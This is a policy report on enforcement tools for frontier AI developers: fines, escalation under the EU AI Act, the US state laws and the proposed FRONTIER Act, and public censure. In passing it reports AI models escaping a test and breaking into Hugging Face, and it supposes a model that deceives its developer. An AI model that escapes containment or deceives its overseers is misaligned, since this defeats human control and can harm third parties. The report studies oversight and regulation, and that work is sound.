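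*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 265 studies of legal measures against corporate offending and found inconclusive results overall. Of the review's 25 average effects, 16 pointed toward deterrence, but only four were statistically significant. Punitive sanctions on their own had no consistent effect. Studies with weaker designs tended to find more deterrence, which suggests that some of the apparent benefit isn't real.

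Combinations of measures did better. Across six studies of companies, the average correlation between multiple measures and less offending was 0.114. This is statistically significant but would explain only about 1 percent of the variation in offending. Simpson and colleagues describe the result as consistent with the enforcement pyramid. This support is weak because the studies covered combinations of different kinds of measures, not necessarily applied in order of severity. A regulator that fined and inspected firms at the same time could produce the same result.

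*What works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and Rorie, 2016), a follow-up, used 80 effects from 58 studies. Among single measures, only regulatory policy, a category that includes inspections, had a significant deterrent effect. Research on responsive regulation itself is sparser. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020) describes a review that narrowed more than 1,000 articles citing Ayres and Braithwaite's book to 30.

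### What carries over to frontier AI

The Clean Air Act data contain more than 100,000 quarters in which a plant was in violation. A regulator of six frontier developers would observe only 24 developer-quarters a year, most of them probably without a known violation. That is too few to measure the effect of escalation in the same way, so the case for it has to depend on whether the same mechanisms would operate on AI developers.

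Escalation helped the EPA largely because it could not know the costs of 100,000 plants, and penalties revealed which repairs were cheap and which were expensive. That reason looks weaker for frontier AI, where a regulator with six companies can study each of them directly. The regulator may still misjudge how willing they are to comply, but it has less need to wait and see which ones hold out. Harrington's reward for good behavior, fewer inspections, would also be unwise for a company whose next model may be much more dangerous than its last, so the regulator would have to offer something else, such as less paperwork.

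Measurement is a bigger obstacle. An air regulator can check whether a plant has a permit or has repaired a leak. Whether a developer tested a model thoroughly enough is a matter of judgment, and competent evaluators could disagree as widely as the Dutch inspectors did. Penalties that escalate on such judgments will look arbitrary to the developer. Regulators could more easily escalate over breaches that anyone can verify, such as a late incident report or a promised test that the developer never ran. But a developer could file everything on time and still release a dangerous model.

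Having few firms does help with communication. Regulators can contact each firm often, and every other developer would follow the first serious case closely, so a single escalation could shape what the whole industry expects, whether regulators explain it well or handle it badly.

None of these studies tests whether milder sanctions make the threat of revocation believable. The Clean Air Act results suggest that a steep increase in fines and scrutiny can change behavior even when closure is unlikely, which is more encouraging for a government that has no license to revoke. But the plants in that study could end the extra scrutiny with a repair that cost them the equivalent of a few hundred thousand dollars in fines. A developer that had to delay a model while its rivals went ahead might choose to accept the scrutiny instead.

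## Which escalating sanctions do AI laws and bills already contain?

An AI regulator can escalate as the EPA does only if the law gives it sanctions between a warning and a shutdown. The European Union and China have such sanctions. California, New York and Illinois have little besides fines. The most complete American set of sanctions is in a bill that Congress has not passed.

### The European Union

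The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, a category that includes frontier models, have applied since August 2025. The European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It now has four enforcement powers, which it exercises through its AI Office.

Article 91 lets the office demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, and possibly access the source code, if the answers are insufficient or it wants to investigate a systemic risk (roughly, the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models). Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine under Article 101 as 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. The higher of the two applies, so the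 €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million.

The Commission can enforce each of these steps with a fine, whether a provider ignores a request, gives misleading answers, or refuses access to a model.

The Commission escalates mostly because it has learned more, whereas Ayres and Braithwaite's regulator escalates when a firm resists. The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern." It can fine a firm for resistance at any stage. Article 93 requires only that withdrawal or recall be necessary and appropriate, so the Commission could in principle skip the milder measures. EU law's general requirement of proportionality would make that hard to defend for a small breach.

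The highest step, requiring a provider to withdraw a dangerous model, is weaker than it looks because refusing carries the same 3 percent maximum fine as sending misleading documents. The Commission must consider how serious an infringement is and how long it lasts, so refusal should bring a larger fine in practice. But a provider that already expected the maximum fine might see little extra cost in also refusing a recall.

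The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, did not postpone these powers. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the package postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products to August 2028. From December 2, 2026, the package also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content showing people without their consent.

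The AI Office has started with its mildest enforcement step, formal requests for information. It sent the first ones on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gave the date as September 1 and reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright.

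The Commission has also said that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said this on September 11, when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents, and he told providers to "get their house in order." In July, OpenAI models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

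高 also reports a more basic complaint from Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, that the EU learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. A regulator that depends on such posts will often start late, however many enforcement steps it has available.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. If a developer fails to do so, the state attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The maximum does not rise for repeat violations, although the attorney general could include several violations in one lawsuit.

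Because the company writes the framework it must follow, it has an incentive to promise less and so reduce its legal exposure.

New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 1, 2027, and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which became law in July 2026, both cap fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither contains any other escalation. New York's legislature originally voted for caps of $10 million and $30 million, along with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that cut the maximum fines by 90% and removed the ban.

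Tripling the maximum penalty gives a developer some reason not to offend again, but it does less to deter delay. A developer that files one report a year late may still have committed only a first violation, unless a court counts the delay as several violations.

Illinois also requires a yearly third-party audit. An audit is not a sanction, but it may improve enforcement more than the extra $2 million because it shortens the time a violation can stay hidden, which mattered a great deal in Scholz's model.

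None of the three laws gives a state agency the power to restrict a model or take it off the market, so anything harsher than a fine would need a court order.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, lets the science ministry investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation. If the company ignores the order, the ministry can fine it up to 30 million won, or about $20,000. That is only about a fiftieth of New York's maximum for a first violation. The ministry has said it will not impose fines during a grace period of at least a year.

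China's amended Cybersecurity Law, also in force since January 2026, comes closest to the textbook pyramid. An authority first warns the company and orders it to correct the problem, and may add a small fine. Fines rise if the company refuses or if harm follows, up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the most serious cases, and the authority can also fine the individuals responsible. Depending on the violation, it can suspend the business, shut down a website or app, and finally revoke the company's business license. Regulators punish violations of the 2023 rules on generative AI under this and other laws. Where no other law provides a penalty, they can warn or publicly criticize a provider, order a correction, and suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

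A Chinese AI company can lose its license to run an online business, but it has no license to train models that could be revoked. The sanctions also enforce different duties from the American ones. The Cybersecurity Law mostly covers network security and unlawful content. Its amendments added an article on AI that supports research and calls for better risk monitoring, but the article carries no penalty. A Chinese developer could lose its license more easily for prohibited content than for careless testing for dangerous capabilities.

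### The FRONTIER Act's duties and fines

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), U.S. House bill H.R. 9925, would enforce duties specific to catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful oversight, or a model escaping control.

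Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the bill on July 23, with Democrat Lori Trahan among its original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In June, Obernolte and Trahan had released a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared that draft with the state laws.

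The duties grow with the size of the developer:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; undergo a yearly outside audit |
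| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Submit to continuing review by a licensed verification organization |

Because of the revenue test, a lavishly funded laboratory with nothing to sell would not have to undergo an audit, however capable its models.

The yearly audit checks whether a developer follows its own framework. The verification organization judges whether the framework and the safety measures are good enough, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would reduce developers' incentive to promise little in them.

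A developer that breaks these rules would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. Skipping an audit for 100 days could therefore cost $100 million, while a single violation in California costs at most $1 million. The US attorney general, or a state attorney general who has opted in, could sue for the penalty and ask for an injunction.

To develop or operate a frontier model, a large developer must register by filing a statement about its ownership and paying a fee. This is a little like licensing, but the bill gives the under secretary no power to refuse or cancel a proper filing, and the penalty for operating without one is $10,000 a day. The only license the government could revoke under the bill is the verification organization's. The organization would lose it if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected,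 unless it had found the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Verifiers would therefore have a strong reason to report problems, and might report too many.

### What happens when a developer refuses a fix?

Suppose a verification organization finds that a very large developer does not adequately monitor the AI agents it uses internally, and recommends better monitoring. The developer has 14 days to describe in writing what it has done or intends to do, and it proposes a much weaker measure. Within another seven days, the verifier gives its opinion that the measure is inadequate. By day 30, the developer has sent that opinion to the under secretary and published a redacted copy of the original assessment.

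The under secretary can then order an ad hoc assessment, a review outside the normal schedule, to check whether the developer has fixed the problem. This review confirms that the developer has not fixed it.

The sequence stops here because the bill does not penalize a developer for refusing a recommended fix. Its punishable violations include failing to hire a verifier, denying it access, missing a reporting deadline and misleading the government. A developer that meets every deadline could therefore disagree with every finding without being penalized.

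The government would have ways to narrow this gap. If the missing monitoring also broke a promise in the developer's framework or one of the minimum requirements, the ordinary daily penalty would apply. The bill also requires the under secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action," though it attaches no clear penalty to them. A court might also decide that a developer required to describe how it will carry out a fix must then carry it out. But Congress could settle the matter by adding one item to the list of violations. The EU's Article 101 already lets the Commission fine a provider for not taking a measure it requested.

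### Emergency orders

If the monitoring failure meant that the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk," the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. A verifier that finds such a risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. An order could cover only certain users, purposes or channels, or apply only while a particular safeguard is missing. It would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by slightly retraining the model and renaming it.

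The secretary would begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the secretary could dispense with both if the danger were too close. The deadlines are tight:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
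| 40 | Last day for the secretary to decide, if the developer waited until day 10 |
| 45 | Provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 134 | A final order issued on day 44 lapses, unless the secretary renews it |

A developer that used all of its time would leave the secretary about five days to turn the decision into a final order. If the secretary did not do so in time, a second provisional order on the same conduct would require materially different facts. A final order would last 90 days. The secretary could renew it any number of times, but only with a new written finding based on current facts. The secretary would have to lift the order once the danger had passed.

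Anyone who violated an order binding on them would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. Willful violations would be crimes punishable by up to 10 years in prison. The attorney general could also get a court order without the usual proof of irreparable harm. The bill is much tougher here than the EU's law, which relies on an administrative fine if a provider refuses to withdraw a model.

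The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but filing suit would not automatically pause the order. Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until a final order was issued. These rules would spare the regulator the long wait for a judge that an American regulator would otherwise face, but they would also let one official stop a company's work for up to 45 days on preliminary evidence.

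The commentary *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act* objects that under the bill the government would learn a lot but could act only on large events. Three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident involve no harm, such as a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The developer must report these incidents, but they do not by themselves justify an order. The objection is mostly right, although the threshold for an order may be lower than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, which read literally means the risk must exist now but the disaster could be some way off. A secretary could argue that a stolen model or one that deceived its developer meets that test, though a more cautious secretary could read the same words as requiring an emergency.

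The FRONTIER Act uses fines as sanctions and orders as precautions, with no step at which repeated breaches lead to a restriction. A developer that defied its auditors for a year would build up daily penalties and might face an injunction, but the secretary could restrict its model only if the model itself presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Ignoring one step therefore does little to trigger the next, unlike in responsive regulation.

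For at least a year, the government would also have the bill's most severe step without much of the inspection meant to come before it. The emergency powers have no starting date, so they would apply as soon as the bill became law. Audits would begin a year later, and reviews by verification organizations later still, because the government would first have to write the rules and license the verifiers.

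Under the bill, the federal government, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. That could rule out a repeat of the June action against Anthropic's Fable, at least if officials cited such a risk as the reason. The bill would also block state rules on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reports. U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. State attorneys general could still enforce the federal duties, but states could not add harsher steps in those areas.

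### Prospects in Congress

The bill's supporters wanted to move fast after the Hugging Face break-in. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee markup in September and for new language on containing models. On September 16, Representatives Lori Trahan and Don Beyer urged House leaders to act immediately (U.S. Representative Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

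The Senate has been slower. By late September, talks between Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said any committee markup would have to wait until after the November election. This Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner offered an alternative on September 24. As Mills describes it, their bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department and set civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. That daily maximum is a quarter of the FRONTIER Act's, but the penalty for a five-day violation could still exceed California's maximum for a single violation.

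### The laws compared

The three American states provide no sanction beyond a fine unless a court intervenes. South Korea has a corrective order as an intermediate step, but the fine for ignoring it is so small that a large developer could do so at almost no cost. China and the EU have intermediate sanctions that lead up to removal from the market, and the EU's apply directly to the risks of frontier models. The FRONTIER Act has substantial fines and strong emergency powers, but the two are only weakly linked. Whether any of these fines would deter a company with billions in revenue is a separate question.

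| Law | Who enforces it | First step | Later steps | Top step | Maximum sum | In force | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission, through the AI Office | Information request | Evaluation; compliance or risk-reduction measures; fines at any stage | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforcement since August 2, 2026 | Information requests since August 2026 |
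| California SB 53 | State attorney general | Civil penalty | None | Civil penalty | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 | No penalty reported |
| New York RAISE Act | State attorney general | Civil penalty | Higher penalty for later violations | Civil penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | January 1, 2027 | Not yet in force |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | State attorney general | Civil penalty | Higher penalty for later violations | Civil penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | Signed July 2026 | No penalty reported |
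| South Korea AI Basic Act | Science ministry | Investigation | Corrective order | Fine | 30 million won (about $20,000) | January 22, 2026 | Fines on hold for at least a year |
| China Cybersecurity Law, as amended | Cyberspace regulator and other authorities | Correction order and warning | Rising fines; suspension | License revocation | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) | January 1, 2026 | No frontier developer reported to have lost a license |
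| Japan AI Promotion Act | National government | Guidance | Publicity | Publicity | None | 2025 | No sanctions to impose |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Commerce Department; federal and state attorneys general | Audit or assessment | Daily penalties; injunction | Emergency order suspending a model, renewable every 90 days | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an order | Not law | None |

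## What can public censure achieve?

Publicity is the harshest step available under Japan's AI law. Most other regulators use it early because it is quick and takes few resources.

A regulator that publishes a finding takes nothing from the firm directly, so any loss depends on how others respond. Customers may leave, investors may sell their shares, and staff may quit or ask for higher pay. Insurers may raise premiums or refuse coverage, and legislators may decide that the existing rules are too weak.

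Official censure consists of published findings, warning letters and lists of violators. It usually follows an investigation in which the authority could demand documents, and a firm that ignores it can often expect a harsher sanction. Private censure, such as a watchdog's report, a safety scorecard or an open letter, relies mostly on what the firm has already published. Private critics also have fewer ways to escalate. According to National Law Review, California's SB 53 gives private parties no right to sue over a violation, so a watchdog that spots one can only publicize it and hope the attorney general acts.

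### What OSHA's press releases did

The best evidence on official censure comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency. In May 2009 its headquarters set a common rule that regional offices issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The agency's director called the policy "regulation by shaming." Only about 1 percent of inspections led to fines large enough to trigger a press release.

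*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) compares firms fined just above OSHA's cutoff for press releases with firms fined just below it, because OSHA publicized the worst offenders and comparing them with all other firms would be misleading. A firm with a $41,000 fine is probably much like one with a $39,000 fine, but OSHA was more likely to issue a press release about the first. OSHA had not announced the cutoff, so firms had no reason to negotiate their fines down to just below it, and Johnson found no sign that they did.

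An earlier draft, Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2017), sets out the calculation. Johnson looked at later inspections of workplaces in the same sector as a fined firm and within 5 kilometers of it. Inspectors found about 0.45 fewer violations per visit near firms fined just above the cutoff than near firms fined just below it. But regional offices followed the rule loosely, and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives about 1.7 fewer violations per visit for each press release OSHA issued, a 73 percent drop from the average of 2.36 near firms just below the cutoff.

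The neighboring workplaces' improvement lasted throughout the three years that Johnson tracked. The effect shrank with distance but was still present at 50 kilometers, while workplaces in other sectors did not improve at any distance. Serious accidents also became rarer. When Johnson repeated the analysis with made-up cutoffs, the effect disappeared, which makes a coincidence unlikely.

In the published version of the paper, Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to get as much improvement as it got from one press release. The 2017 draft counted only workplaces within 5 kilometers and put the number at 40 or more, which Johnson thought was probably far too low. The figure depends on how it is calculated, but even 40 inspections cost much more than a press release.

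Neighboring managers reduced other violations at least as much as the specific problems that the press release described, which suggests they were not just reacting to news about what inspectors were looking for. The improvement appeared only where unions were strong, even if the workplace itself had no union. Johnson concluded that employers feared what workers might do with bad publicity. Customers could react too. The Sanford School of Public Policy at Duke University, where Johnson taught, gives the example of a flavoring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after an OSHA press release. It also cites a former OSHA director, who recalled company lawyers saying their clients worried more about the press releases than about the fines.

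The finding about unions may be the most useful for AI. Few AI researchers belong to a union, but they have bargaining power because people who can train frontier models are scarce and rivals are eager to hire them. If a regulator found that a developer had misled the public about safety, the damage might therefore be greater among its researchers than among its customers. Censure would work this way only if enough researchers cared about the violation, and some may think the rule is silly or have too much unvested stock to leave.

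The 73 percent figure probably does not carry over to frontier developers. Local managers learned from OSHA's press releases about a threat they had not known existed, whereas frontier developers already read critical stories about themselves every week, and one more may not change much. Each OSHA release also followed an inspection and a large fine, so Johnson measured what publicity added to ordinary enforcement, not the effect of publicity alone.

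### Japan's reliance on publicity

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 obliges businesses that use AI to cooperate with government measures, but sets no fine or other penalty for refusing. According to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, Article 16 lets the government give guidance and advice to a business that fails to meet its obligations, and the government may also publish relevant information.

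Japan's government told parliament it would use these powers to give guidance to businesses that use AI maliciously, or to warn the public about harmful types of AI service or particular services by name (Taylor Wessing, 2025). According to Clifford Chance's *Japan's Inaugural AI Regulations* (2025), the bill's abstract wording left the extent of the government's authority unclear. Japan chose this light approach on purpose. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* connects it to "agile governance," the idea that rigid rules for a fast-moving technology soon become obsolete and may hold back innovation.

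Nobody seems to have reported the government naming a company under the act so far. The threat is credible in that the government can publish a warning with little effort, but it is a small threat for some firms. A Japanese company that needs the goodwill of several ministries has good reason to avoid a public rebuke, but a foreign developer with a small office in Tokyo may wait for the bad press to pass.

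### Naming firms before a finding

OSHA named firms after inspectors had found violations. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks and other financial firms, wanted to name firms while it was still investigating them, before it had found any misconduct. Its policy was to announce investigations of firms only in "exceptional circumstances." Clifford Chance's *FCA drops 'name and shame' proposals for regulated firms* (2025) explains that in February 2024 the FCA proposed to apply a public interest test instead.

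The FCA argued that announcing investigations when they open would make its enforcement work more transparent and protect consumers. A customer of a bad firm would rather hear about an investigation at the start than at the end. The industry rejected the idea almost unanimously. According to CMS's *Regulator retreat*, the original plan gave a firm only one business day's notice. The FCA extended this to ten days and agreed to consider the effect on the firm, but the industry still objected.

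The main complaint was that early disclosure could tarnish a firm that turned out to have done nothing wrong. Accountancy Age's *FCA abandons plan to ‘name and shame’ more firms under investigation* (2025) reports that government officials also opposed the plan, and that the FCA dropped it in March 2025, citing the lack of consensus and concerns about firms' reputations. AIMA, an investment industry body that had fought the original plan, quotes the final policy in *FCA confirms it will not go ahead* (2025). The policy keeps the exceptional circumstances test and adds three situations in which the FCA can disclose more.

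The case for naming a firm before an investigation ends is stronger in AI than in banking, because models go out of date quickly. If an investigation takes two years, the finding will concern a model that hardly anyone still uses. But early naming could also be more unfair in AI, because a developer trying to raise billions of dollars could lose the money over an investigation that later clears it. Describing the problem without naming the firm would do little to protect it, since there are so few frontier developers that readers would guess which one it was.

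A regulator could avoid much of this by publishing undisputed facts the next day, such as a missed filing deadline, and hearing the company's side before publishing a view on anything less clear-cut. A warning about an urgent danger is a precaution, so the regulator should be able to issue it without first finding the company at fault.

### What private critics have achieved

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in late March 2025 without a model card, the document in which it usually reports on safety. On April 9, Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought this broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google published a card later that month. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google added a mention of outside testers on April 28 but did not name them.

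Fortune reported that 60 British parliamentarians signed a PauseAI letter in August accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments. They wanted a timeline for future safety reports. Google DeepMind told TIME that it was keeping its commitments and that its testers included the UK's AI Security Institute. TIME confirmed that the institute did not have access to the model before release. The April coverage may have sped up the model card's publication, although Google might have published it anyway. The letter came five months after the release and mostly produced a denial.

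Complaints against developers now have more legal weight in California because SB 53 makes developers' safety frameworks binding. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high," and at that level the framework called for protections against a misbehaving model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. OpenAI believed that this model could not, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test.

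In May OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers four kinds of risk, including loss of control, where people cannot reliably direct or shut down a model. In it, OpenAI said it would assign each new model a risk tier from one to three for each kind. It then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers, and in September the Midas Project accused it of breaking California's AI safety law at least three times. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its older framework, which the Midas Project says has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In November it rated another new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, under the older framework (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

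The watchdog got two public denials and no visible change in how OpenAI reports on its models. California has not announced a penalty over either complaint. In February the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and its November lawsuit against OpenAI centers on the Hugging Face break-in.

The break-in was a much bigger embarrassment, and OpenAI changed its position afterward. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, the law it had opposed a year earlier (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). One expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors, and that the request could help it look responsible to regulators and investors. Both motives are plausible. A company with a damaged reputation has reason to support stricter rules, but it will tend to support rules that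 also benefit it.

Scorecards extend the criticism to the whole industry. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The highest grade in both its July and December 2025 editions was a C+. The graders work largely from public documents, so a company can raise its grade by publishing a new policy without changing how it builds models. Publishing the policy is still useful, because critics can then check whether the company follows it.

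Some groups have decided that criticism is not enough. On November 12, 2026, a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to stop them from developing new models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

### Where censure is weak

Customers can punish a developer only if they can switch to a better one. BP's sales and profit margins fell after its 2010 oil spill, as Johnson's draft notes, and drivers can easily buy gas elsewhere. Many businesses could switch AI models almost as easily, but only a few companies make the best ones, and when the top grade is a C+, customers have no obviously safe supplier to choose. They may also care less about a risk to outsiders than about a fault in the service they pay for. Censure should therefore work better when it distinguishes a developer from its rivals. For example, a table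 showing that four of six developers filed their reports on time gives customers a reason to question the other two.

Investors have less influence over a company whose founders control the votes, as Anthropic's founders will under its planned stock listing. But investors can still refuse to buy such a company's shares, which matters to a developer that has to keep raising money for data centers.

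Publicity about a dangerous model can also work as advertising. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cybersecurity risk rating, "critical," which means the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks by itself. A security company might see that as a reason to use the model. A regulator can reduce this problem by criticizing what the developer did instead of describing what the model can do, since news that a company skipped a test it had promised to run will impress few customers.

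Finally, the developers that publish the most are the easiest to shame. The Midas Project could point to missing risk tiers only because OpenAI had promised them in writing. Censure therefore adds to the incentive that SB 53 already gives developers to promise little. Private critics can do little about this, but a legislature can require every developer to publish the same information, so that withholding it becomes a violation too.

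## How large must a fine be to matter to a frontier developer?

A fine deters a firm if the firm expects to lose more by breaking a rule than it would gain. Becker (1974, first published 1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, began the modern economic analysis of this problem, and Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, survey what followed. The basic result needs four symbols:

- *g* is the firm's gain from the violation
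- *h* is the harm the violation does to others
- *p* is the chance that the authority catches and fines the firm
- *f* is the size of the fine

Suppose a firm gains *g* from a violation that does harm *h*, and the authority catches violations with probability *p* and imposes a fine *f*. The expected fine is *pf*, so a firm that cares only about money will obey if *pf* is greater than *g*. A government that instead wants the firm to take account of the harm sets *f* = *h*/*p*, which makes the expected fine equal to the harm. If the authority catches one violation in four, the fine should be four times the harm. Under this formula, the firm will still break the rule whenever its gain exceeds the harm.

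### A developer that releases a model early

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue releases a model 90 days before it finishes the required tests. The head start earns it an extra $500 million, about 4 percent of its revenue over those 90 days. It has a 25 percent chance of being caught and fined.

The revenue figure is realistic. 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of September. Anthropic's was about $81 billion a month later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

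| Maximum fine | Total | Time the developer needs to earn it | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California; first violation in New York and Illinois) | $1 million | 11 minutes | $250,000 |
| $3 million (later violations in New York and Illinois) | $3 million | 32 minutes | $750,000 |
| $1 million a day for 90 days (FRONTIER Act) | $90 million | 16 hours | $22.5 million |
| 3% of worldwide turnover (EU) | $1.5 billion | 11 days | $375 million |

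None of these expected fines reaches $500 million. The first three wouldn't deter the developer even if it were certain to pay them. The EU's maximum fine would deter it only if the chance of paying were above one in three. A state attorney general could try to count the early release as many violations, but at $1 million each and a 25 percent chance of success, the expected fine would exceed $500 million only if there were more than 2,000 violations.

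The EU's maximum fine is also lower relative to current revenue for a fast-growing company, because the AI Act uses turnover in the preceding financial year. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rose from $1.4 billion in 2025 to $17 billion in 2026. If the developer in the example had earned $20 billion the year before, its maximum fine would be $600 million and its expected fine $150 million. Two developers with the same customers could also face different maximums because they count revenue differently. 凤凰网 notes that Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

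The $500 million figure for the gain may be far too low. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). If a well-timed release raised that valuation by 1 percent, its shareholders would gain $12.5 billion, and even a $1.5 billion fine that was certain to be imposed would look like a reasonable expense. But OpenAI would have to pay the fine in cash, and it had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, so it would probably have to raise more money or buy less computing power. A fine of that size would hurt OpenAI more than it would hurt a rich company like Google.

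### Catching more violations

Becker pointed out that a large fine and a high chance of being caught can substitute for each other. Inspections cost the government money, while a fine only transfers it, so the cheapest policy in theory is to inspect rarely and fine as heavily as possible.

For frontier AI, raising the chance of detection seems better than raising fines, because legislatures have capped the fines and a regulator has only a handful of companies to inspect. In the example, the EU fine is $1.5 billion, so raising the chance of being caught from 25 to 35 percent would lift the expected fine from $375 million to $525 million, just enough to deter.

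The regulator also has to judge cases correctly. Polinsky and Shavell show that fining an innocent firm weakens deterrence just as clearing a guilty one does, because both shrink the difference between what violators and law-abiding firms can expect to pay. If the regulator wrongly clears one in ten guilty developers it investigates and wrongly fines one in ten innocent ones, deterrence falls by a fifth. The $525 million then deters only as much as $420 million would, and the early release is profitable again. Even competent evaluators can disagree about whether a developer tested a model well enough, so the actual error rate may be higher than 10 percent.

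### When the harm exceeds what the firm owns

The formula *f* = *h*/*p* fails when the harm *h* is catastrophic. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains that a person with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because $30,000 is all they can lose. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might likewise build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage.

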